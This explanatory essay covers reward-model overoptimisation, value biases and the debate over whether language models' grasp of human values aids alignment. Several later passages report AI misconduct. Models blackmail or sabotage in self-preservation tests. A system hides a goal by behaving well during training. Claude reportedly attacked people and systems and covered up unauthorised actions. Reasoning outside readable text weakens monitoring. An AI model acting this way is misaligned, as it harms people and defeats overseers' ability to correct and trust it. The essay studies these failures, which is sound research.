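gain in proxy reward × variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of error).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average on the proxy is, on average, 2 points above average on the gold standard. Only half of the apparent improvement is real, but the gold reward keeps rising no matter how strongly one selects on the proxy.

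The gold reward can fall only if the errors get worse as optimisation continues. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is that the outputs stop resembling the reward model's training data. For example, a reward model that has learned to reward length will still give high scores to answers far longer than any in its training data, even though the extra length no longer improves them. On this interpretation, a lower β means that larger reward models score unfamiliar outputs more accurately.

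Developers can also collect new comparisons of the optimised outputs and retrain the reward model. If they divide the optimisation into k equal rounds, each with a fresh reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an extra gold reward of βd log k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same and that the distances of the rounds add up to d, and it must fail once the rounds are short enough. Since the gain is proportional to β, small reward models should benefit most from retraining.

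### Larger judges for creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied newer models on short-story writing, a task with no correct answers. Its reward models are language models that read two stories and write which is better, so they are usually called judges. Answer-only judges give a verdict immediately, while reasoning judges write out their reasoning first.

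The gold judge had 32 billion parameters and learned from 21,000 pairs of stories on Reddit, where the story with more votes counted as the better one. On 1,000 other pairs, it agreed with the votes 79 per cent of the time. It then labelled about 21,800 pairs of human-written stories, which the researchers used to train judges with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

The researchers used each judge to train a separate language model, the writer, which had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. The writer produced two stories for each prompt, the judge compared them in both orders, and training made the preferred story more likely. Every ten steps, the researchers saved some of the writer's stories for the gold judge to compare. They converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, which are used in chess and are Bradley–Terry scores on a different scale. A lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds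 of being preferred.

Larger answer-only judges produced better writers, even when the judge was bigger than the writer. A 4-billion-parameter writer reached a peak rating of 1,488 with a judge of its own size, 1,549 with an 8-billion-parameter judge and 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge. At those ratings, the gold judge should prefer stories from the writer trained with the largest judge to stories from the one trained with the smallest about 79 per cent of the time. Reasoning judges also improved with size, but less regularly. The same writer peaked at 1,507 with the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge but at 1,451 with the 14-billion-parameter one.

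Raychev and colleagues fitted a formula to 16 runs. In this formula, doubling the size of an answer-only judge adds about 136 points to the average of a run's five best ratings, and doubling the size of the writer adds about 176. The formula has six coefficients for 16 data points, so it describes these runs better than it predicts others.

At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge on the test pairs more often than answer-only judges did. But in seven of eight matched settings, the writer trained with the answer-only judge reached a higher peak rating.

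| Writer's parameters | Judge's parameters | Lead of answer-only judge at peak (Elo points) | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | 41 | −67 to 143 |
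| 4 billion | 14 billion | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | 302 | 158 to 573 |

Five of the eight intervals are entirely above zero. The intervals reflect uncertainty about the ratings of these particular writers and do not measure how much the results would change if the researchers repeated the training.

Larger writers also peaked sooner under 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges. The 8-billion-parameter writer peaked near step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter writer near step 320, while the two smaller writers were still close to their best at the end, around step 460. Between steps 320 and 460, the 4-billion-parameter writer's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge, on a separate scale, fell from 803 to 501. The gold judge should therefore prefer the step-320 stories to the step-460 stories about 85 per cent of the time.

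Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger language models may start exploiting a reward model's weaknesses after fewer training steps. Gao and colleagues had found no such effect when they compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, whose gold rewards peaked at almost the same distance from the starting model. The results do not directly contradict each other, because the studies used different kinds of reward model and Gao and colleagues measured distance rather than training steps.

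The comparison between answer-only and reasoning judges has two weaknesses. The researchers trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause of the difference in results. The gold judge was also an answer-only model from the same Qwen3 family as all the others, so it may share quirks with the answer-only judges. When a different Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters compared the best stories from two of the settings, it preferred the answer-only side in 42 of 80 cases, which is too close to half to be conclusive.

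A high gold rating can also hide obvious faults. When the writer and the answer-only judge had 4 billion parameters each, 94 per cent of the writer's stories at its peak began with the same line. A judge that compares only two stories at a time cannot detect this repetition, but anyone who read ten of them would notice it.

### Accuracy on a fixed test and usefulness in training

A fixed test measures how often a reward model picks the better response from pairs chosen in advance. During training, the responses come from a model that is being updated to get higher scores from the reward model, so a mistake that is rare in the test can become common.

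Suppose one reward model picks the better story in 80 per cent of all pairs, with its errors scattered at random. Another is right about 85 per cent of ordinary pairs but always scores a story with a twist ending higher, even when the twist ruins it. If 2 per cent of the test pairs contain one story with a ruinous twist, the second reward model has the higher test accuracy, at 83 per cent. But training against it rewards these twists, so the model being trained uses them more often. Once half of the new pairs contain one story with a ruinous twist, the second reward model's accuracy falls to about 43 per cent, while the first's stays at 80 per cent.

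Some mistakes also affect training more than others. Raychev and colleagues point out that two judges with the same error rate can push a model in different directions if they err on different pairs, but they did not test whether this explains their results.

Video reward models with similar accuracy can also differ in usefulness. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models to detect physically impossible motion and deformed bodies. The models had almost the same accuracy, 77.6 and 78.3 per cent, but a video generator scored 0.17 for motion quality when trained with the first and 0.33 when trained with the second.

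The first model learned only from pairs of a good video and a bad one. Nothing in this training limits how much the scores of good videos may differ, so a few can get extremely high scores because of an irrelevant feature. The generator then learns to produce that feature. The second model also learned from pairs of good videos, with a penalty for scoring them differently, which removed many of these extremes. A test that only checks whether good videos outscore bad ones can miss this improvement.

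### What larger reward models do better

Researchers at Nvidia trained reward models of four sizes on 82,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Nemotron-Cascade*). Accuracy rose from 92.0 per cent with 7 billion parameters to 93.2 with 14 billion, 93.6 with 32 billion and 95.2 with 72 billion. The largest model therefore made about 40 per cent fewer errors than the smallest.

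The difference was easier to see when the researchers used the reward models to train a language model with 7 billion parameters. The language model raised its reward by writing longer answers when trained with the smallest reward model, but its answers stayed much more stable in length with the largest. Training with the largest also gave the best results on a test of helpfulness that adjusts for length and formatting. Reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor language models, but the highest-scoring reward model did not always produce the best one.

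*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, and that smaller models again extrapolate more strongly from simple features such as length.

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) tracked how the effect of answer length on reward models' choices changes during training. They trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million comparisons built from votes on answers at the question-and-answer site StackExchange. Early in training, a model picked the right answer 82 per cent of the time when the longer answer had more votes, but only 57 per cent of the time when the shorter one did. As training continued, the first figure barely changed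 and the second rose slowly. The models' choices depended on length more than the voters' choices did, and this difference tended to shrink with more data and larger models.

The benefits of size depended on the kind of test. On adversarial tests, which pair a good answer with one that looks good but contains an error or misses the point, all three models improved steadily with more data. On the six tests with checkable answers, such as mathematics, programming and science questions, the smallest model did not improve on any. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the largest model improved on all six.

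On tests of subjective preference, more data did not help a model of any size, and the two larger models performed about equally well. Part of the reason is that larger models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the people and AI systems that labelled the tests preferred long, heavily formatted answers. After Wang, Lin and colleagues adjusted for style, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of these tests, but the adjustment did not explain why more data had failed to help. The researchers suspect that the forum votes and the test labels also conflict in other ways.

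A larger model cannot resolve such a conflict by becoming more accurate, because there is no single set of preferences to predict. If half of the readers like brief answers and half like long ones, any reward model that gives each answer a single score will fail to match many readers' preferences, whatever its size.

### Small models that match larger ones

A small reward model with better training can match a much larger one. Wang, Lin and colleagues took some models that had been trained on the 15 million forum comparisons and some that had not, and trained them all further on about 7,000 comparisons labelled by experts. On one adversarial test, the 7-billion-parameter model with the forum training scored 86.6 per cent, and the 72-billion-parameter model without it scored 83.1 per cent. The two were practically equal, at 64.9 and 64.8 per cent, on a test of human preferences from a public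 chatbot ranking. The larger model did clearly better on a test of specialist knowledge, scoring 70.2 per cent to the smaller model's 66.5 per cent.

The choice of base model, the pretrained model from which a reward model starts, can matter more than doubling its size. Wang, Lee and colleagues built one reward model from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model. It scored 46.4 per cent on RewardBench with reasoning mode on and 91.7 per cent with it off, which was still slightly below the 7-billion-parameter model from the older Qwen2.5 family.

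Developers can also make a weak reward model safer to optimise against. With their 7-billion-parameter reward model, the Nvidia researchers limited extreme scores, penalised the language model for moving too far from its starting point and changed how they averaged the training loss. Training then stayed stable for 950 steps instead of 350. The 72-billion-parameter reward model needed none of these measures.

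### Values from the base model

Reward models also inherit preferences from their base models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every word in each model's vocabulary as a possible answer. Llama-based models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while Gemma-based models favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". On average, five of the ten top-scoring answers from the Gemma-based models were about relationships and none were about achievement.

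The same difference already existed in the pretrained models. To measure it, the researchers compared the probability p that a Gemma model gives to a word with the probability q that a Llama model gives to it:

score = ½(p + q)(log q − log p).

A positive score means that Llama gives the word a higher probability than the other model does. Multiplying by the average probability keeps words that are unlikely under both models from dominating the results. In a comparison of two small models, "Freedom" scored 0.50, the highest of about 85,500 possible answers, and "Love" scored −0.39, the lowest apart from a formatting symbol.

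Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, using the same comparisons for both. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed only during the first third of training. In other runs, roughly 100,000 comparisons largely removed it. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from both of the others after that many. A gap also remained between two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method was designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities and may have preserved its biases too.

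People who compare answers about tax or cooking rarely reveal whether they value love above freedom. When the comparisons leave such a question open, the base model's existing tendencies can determine the reward model's answer. More parameters may not help, because the gap between "Love" and "Freedom" grew with the size of the Gemma model and, with one exception, the Llama model. Larger pretrained models from different developers were thus further apart on this question. The researchers trained their own reward models only at the two small sizes, so it is still unclear whether larger ones need more comparisons to lose the bias.

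### Testing the genome prediction

The argument that traces values to the genome suggests that a model holding much less information than the genome should be bad at judging values. At the measured 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter, a model needs between 1.7 and 3.1 billion parameters to hold as much information as the genome. If the prediction is right, reward models above this range should do much better than those below it.

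Gao and colleagues found no such jump. Nearly all of their proxies were below the range, and the proxies' performance improved smoothly from 3 million parameters upwards. A 3-million-parameter model can hold at most about a six-hundredth as much information as the genome, yet it learned something about the gold model's preferences. Only two smaller models, which the researchers left out of their analysis, performed close to chance.

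Two of the later studies fit the prediction better. On the subjective tests in *WorldPM*, the 7- and 72-billion-parameter models had similar results, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model's results differed markedly. Lian and colleagues saw larger gains when they scaled their video reward model from 1 to 8 billion parameters than from 8 to 14 billion. In both studies, the genome's size falls between the sizes of the two smallest models. But many other possible thresholds fall in the same ranges, and a small model could fail because it processes text poorly or misses details in a video, regardless of what it has learned about values.

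Success by a small model would not refute the genome argument either. The genome's length is only an upper limit, and most benchmarks need only a small part of human values. Where people tend to prefer longer answers, a model can beat chance by picking the longer one, which takes one line of code. Many of the other questions are about mathematics, programming or facts. Even a perfect score on 1,000 pairs gives only 1,000 bits of evidence about what a model has learned, while the genome holds 6.2 billion bits.

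A better test would compare models of many sizes on two sets of questions, one about values and one about other subjects, matched for how hard they are to read and reason about. The value questions would need to include rare cases where length, politeness and other simple cues point to the wrong answer. If small models did as well as large ones on the other subjects but much worse on values, that would be evidence that values take more capacity than the small models have.

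## Representing human values and acting on them

The fifth step in the reasoning from size goes from representing human values to acting on them. Much of the debate about this step goes back to Matthew Barnett's LessWrong post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett argued that GPT-4 was evidence that part of the alignment problem is easier than researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, had expected.

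### A usable function for judging outcomes

Barnett claims that people can use GPT-4 as a function that takes a description of an outcome and returns a judgement of how good it is, about as reliably as an ordinary person. MIRI called the task of obtaining such a function "value identification". Barnett does not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

A system that understands human values might still lie about them or stay silent, so understanding is not enough. A usable function representing those values gives answers that people can read and pass on to another program. If someone describes a rescue in which an explosion throws a person's mother out of a burning building, GPT-4 can say that this is a bad outcome, even though nobody wrote a rule about explosions.

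Barnett cites MIRI researchers to show that MIRI expected value identification to be hard. Nate Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares distinguished choosing the right objective from getting a system to pursue it, and Barnett concludes that MIRI thought both were hard.

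Barnett guesses that MIRI expected computers to understand language only shortly before AGI, too late to help with alignment. In 2010, Yudkowsky praised someone's remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, has since acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky predicted such good language models so early.

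Barnett argues that the complexity of human values is much less of an obstacle if a usable function exists. Developers then only have to make a system base its goals on the function's output, and a reference to the function can be short even if the function itself takes megabytes to describe.

One weakness is that Barnett judges GPT-4 by the standard of an ordinary person, while his post defines value identification as requiring a function that a system can safely optimise. Reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiments were useful at first, but after enough optimisation they gave their highest scores to worse answers. A participant in the debate over Barnett's post expected GPT-4's judgements to fail in the same way if a system far more capable than humans optimised for them.

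### What has to go into the preferences

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misunderstood the older argument. He said he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict what people approve of, and that the hard part was shaping what it wants. In May 2024, he added a note to the essay containing the burning-building story that explains that the complexity of human values matters because of what developers must get a superintelligence to value.

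Barnett answered that the post had never attributed the other view to MIRI, and the two then argued about the function itself. Yudkowsky granted that a perfect black box for evaluating outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment. But he argued that the box would not make what the AI has to value any less complex, and that nobody knows how to make an AI's preferences refer to the box, or to anything else.

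A function that represents human values also has to exist physically. Yudkowsky's example is a person who presses a button when an outcome is good. An AI whose goal is to have the button pressed could achieve it just as well by drugging the person or building a robot to seize the button. A copy of GPT-4 on a server would have similar weaknesses, since the AI could describe its plans misleadingly or tamper with the copy.

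Barnett expects people to be able to keep control of the evaluation because checking work tends to be easier than doing it, and people can use AI tools that have no goals of their own to help. Barnett also thinks Yudkowsky's objections concern inner alignment, or getting a system to pursue a given objective. The post was about outer alignment, or choosing the right objective. Yudkowsky rejects this division, which other researchers introduced years after the original essay.

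Other participants tried to work out what complexity adds to Yudkowsky's case. One reconstruction is that training gives an AI some goal, nobody knows how to steer training towards a particular goal, and complex goals are less likely than simple ones to appear without steering. Another participant objected that this argument barely depends on complexity, because if goals arose at random, even a goal that takes 50 bits to specify would appear about once in 10¹⁵ attempts.

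Complexity matters more when developers have partial control. Suppose they can reliably set 1,000 bits of a system's goal and leave the rest to chance. They can choose any goal of up to 1,000 bits, but their chance of getting a given 1,050-bit goal is about 1 in 10¹⁵. They have effectively no chance of getting a given million-bit goal unless the system already represents it and a short reference can pick it out. Nobody knows how many bits developers control, but Barnett's function would help a great deal in this situation.

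### Asking GPT or phoning a stranger

One commenter summarised the dispute in terms of bits of information, deliberately simplifying both positions. In this simplified version, Yudkowsky argues that complex values are a small target, so an AI will not come to care about them by chance. Barnett replies that a very short message can now point to roughly the right values, because the message can be code that calls GPT and asks it what is good. Barnett himself called the summary reasonably accurate.

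At 8 bits per character, "ask GPT what is good" takes 160 bits. A critic replied that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up. "Dial a random number and ask what is good" takes 328 bits, still a tiny amount. Both figures are conditional description lengths, the first given GPT and the second given the telephone network and the people on it. Strangers know a great deal about human values, yet nobody thinks phoning them would solve alignment, so the critic wanted a specific example of GPT-4 making part of the problem easier.

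Barnett's defenders replied that the phone call fails for reasons that do not apply to a model built into the system. A stranger on the phone would not know the background to a decision, could not absorb all of it, and would be too slow to consult about every choice. A built-in model could share the system's knowledge and follow its reasoning as it happens. Another defender said phoning a human fails mainly because the human is less intelligent than the system.

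These replies explain why a built-in model would give better advice, but the system still has to follow it. "Ask GPT what is good and do it" takes 240 bits, and "ask GPT what is good and avoid it" takes 264. Both use the same knowledge of human values, and the 24-bit difference gives little protection against the second.

The wording of the question also matters. One participant who was sceptical of Barnett's conclusion agreed that referring to human judgement is probably better than trying to write human values down, but would rather refer to careful people than to GPT's model of them. Small flaws in the model's representation of how people reflect could compound and lead to conclusions far from the ones people would reach.

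Another sceptic would not want a superintelligence to act on everyday morality. Safer goals might include having little impact on the world, or corrigibility, which means accepting correction from people. The sceptic argued that the training text lacks such goals because humans do not have them. Someone replied that people do write about them, and that corrigibility is largely an elaboration of "keep doing what these people say". If so, a pretrained model could help specify these goals too.

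A participant who thought language models were useful for alignment suggested making AI systems reason in text that people can read. This approach has become less dependable since 2023. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who read only the written reasoning may therefore miss more of what leads to a decision.

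### The cheapest goal that scores well

One commenter proposed measuring a goal's complexity given the system's world model, which is everything the system has learned about how the world works. This applies the conditional description length to goals. By this measure, the case for optimism is strong, because preference comparisons that could never teach human values from scratch might be enough to select them in a system that already represents them.

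However, pretraining also makes other goals easier to specify, so developers need to know which of the goals that score well in training is easiest to specify. It might be acting on the intended values, getting a high score, or something that has little to do with either.

An unrelated goal can survive training if the system understands its situation. For example, a system might have the goal of controlling as many computers as possible and be able to predict that developers will change its goals if it behaves badly. Behaving well until training ends would then protect that goal. More data of the same kind may not expose the goal, because the reward depends on what the system does and not on why. Rewarding a system for confessing to hidden goals has a similar flaw, since it may learn to confess whether or not it has any.

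One comparison of lengths would not be enough, as a simple calculation shows. If training selects only among goals that score well, with probability proportional to 2^(−length), a goal 20 bits longer than the intended values is about a million times less likely to be selected. But a million such goals would together be about as likely as the intended values. Real training does not follow this rule exactly, and nobody has measured these lengths or counted the possible goals of a language model.

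The order in which a system learns could help it acquire human values. If those values are easy to specify given its world model, the system might adopt them before it knows enough about its training to behave well for other reasons.

A sceptic used chess to explain why simple goals still need careful selection. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, received 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. From this reward it learned to evaluate positions in a way that takes millions of bits to describe. Reversing the sign of the reward would barely change the length of its description, but the trained program would prefer entirely different positions.

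### Predicting preferences and having them

Yudkowsky's reply depends on the distinction between what a system predicts and what it prefers. One participant asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 merely predicts human preferences and does not share them, and what evidence would look different if it did have preferences. Pretraining rewards accurate prediction, but that does not show how the finished network produces its answers.

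The participants in the discussion did not agree on a test. One person pointed out that a language model only outputs probabilities for the next token, and a surrounding program turns them into text or actions, so any agency might belong to the model and program together. This person would accept that a complete simulation of a human brain has preferences, but thought current models resemble brains too little to say the same of them.

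Another participant was willing to say that current models care about people's preferences, but thought the dispute was about how robustly they care. A system that cared robustly would not also care about things that conflict with those preferences, would not confuse human values with human approval, and would keep its values under much stronger optimisation. This participant would become more optimistic if developers could make models resist manipulative prompts without separate filters on their inputs and outputs.

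These conditions are easier to test than caring itself, but testing them still involves judging a system from its behaviour in a limited set of situations. Because the correct answers were known, Laubrock could show that models represented whether a statement was true without using that information. Researchers have no known correct answers to check a model's goals against.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that a model can know a set of values without fully adopting them. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should think and behave. Afterwards, the models answered differently when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. The gap remained even in Claude Opus 4.5, a finished product. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the models do not fully identify with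 the Claude character.

Lindsey describes the same difficulty in investigations of real misconduct. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people and computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Finding the cause often requires knowing what the model was "thinking" at the time, so Anthropic's interpretability team is developing ways to monitor models' internal activity directly.

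### Same network, different behaviour

Kutasov and colleagues also tested whether training could change a model's conduct in fictional dilemmas. In one, a model learns that the employee about to wipe it is having an affair, and it could use this for blackmail. In the other two, it has a chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Across the three tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 per cent of the time.

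The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Although every example showed the right choice, the rate fell only to 15 per cent. They then produced new examples in which the AI more often explained the ethical reasons for its choice, and the rate fell to 3 per cent.

A different kind of training needed far less text. It used examples in which a user, rather than the AI, faces an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around an oversight rule to achieve a reasonable goal, and the AI gives thoughtful advice.

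| Training added to Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Resisting them, with more ethical reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users on ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on test-like cases reduced misbehaviour in these tests but not in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits. Among Anthropic's released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also trained on test-like cases, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5.

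Every row of the table starts from the same model, so storage capacity cannot explain the differences. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice, then revised each answer using the relevant part of the constitution, so the advice did not come from a more knowledgeable source either. Without that last revision, the rate was 19 per cent instead of about 1 per cent. The model could therefore write better advice than it first gave, and training on the improved advice changed how it acted.

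This supports Barnett's side of the argument because it is a specific way to use a model's knowledge of values to improve its conduct. It also fits the evidence that a pretrained model may need only a little extra information to behave differently. But the tests cannot show whether the model adopted the values in the constitution or learned a simpler pattern that produces the same choices in these dilemmas.

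Training on documents about the constitution also helped, especially when combined with fictional stories about admirable AIs. In one experiment, the combination reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In other runs, the benefits of constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think that a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining when its safety training does not cover a situation. Given a dramatic dilemma, it may continue the story as a science-fiction writer would, with an AI that turns on people. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. A larger network has more capacity to represent both human values and the details of how villains behave.

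Earlier training can also change what a model learns from the same examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations. Two models given the same fine-tuning could adopt different values if the earlier documents described different specifications. The same demonstrations were therefore compatible with different values, just as comparisons can fit more than one reward function.

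Other results are more favourable to training aimed at particular tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used AI agents to develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in longer behavioural audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. The agents had to improve several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving the model's general abilities, which may have discouraged narrow fixes.

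Lindsey is less encouraged by work on Anthropic's own models and writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the success of the advice data, because Kutasov and colleagues had to compare many datasets to find one that generalised well. When a model clearly has room to represent human values, poor generalisation points to a problem with what training selects, which more parameters would not necessarily fix.

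Kutasov and colleagues do not expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training environments reward cheating. They mostly tested small and medium-sized Claude models, and they cannot rule out dangerous behaviour in situations their tests do not cover. More capable systems will face choices that no current test covers, such as whether to resist correction when resistance could succeed.

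Some researchers are optimistic about current models for these reasons but still worry about later ones. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (2025) considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but is still very worried about the alignment of future systems. Hubinger would probably choose the values that Claude 3 Opus would endorse on reflection over those that a median human would, though it would be close.
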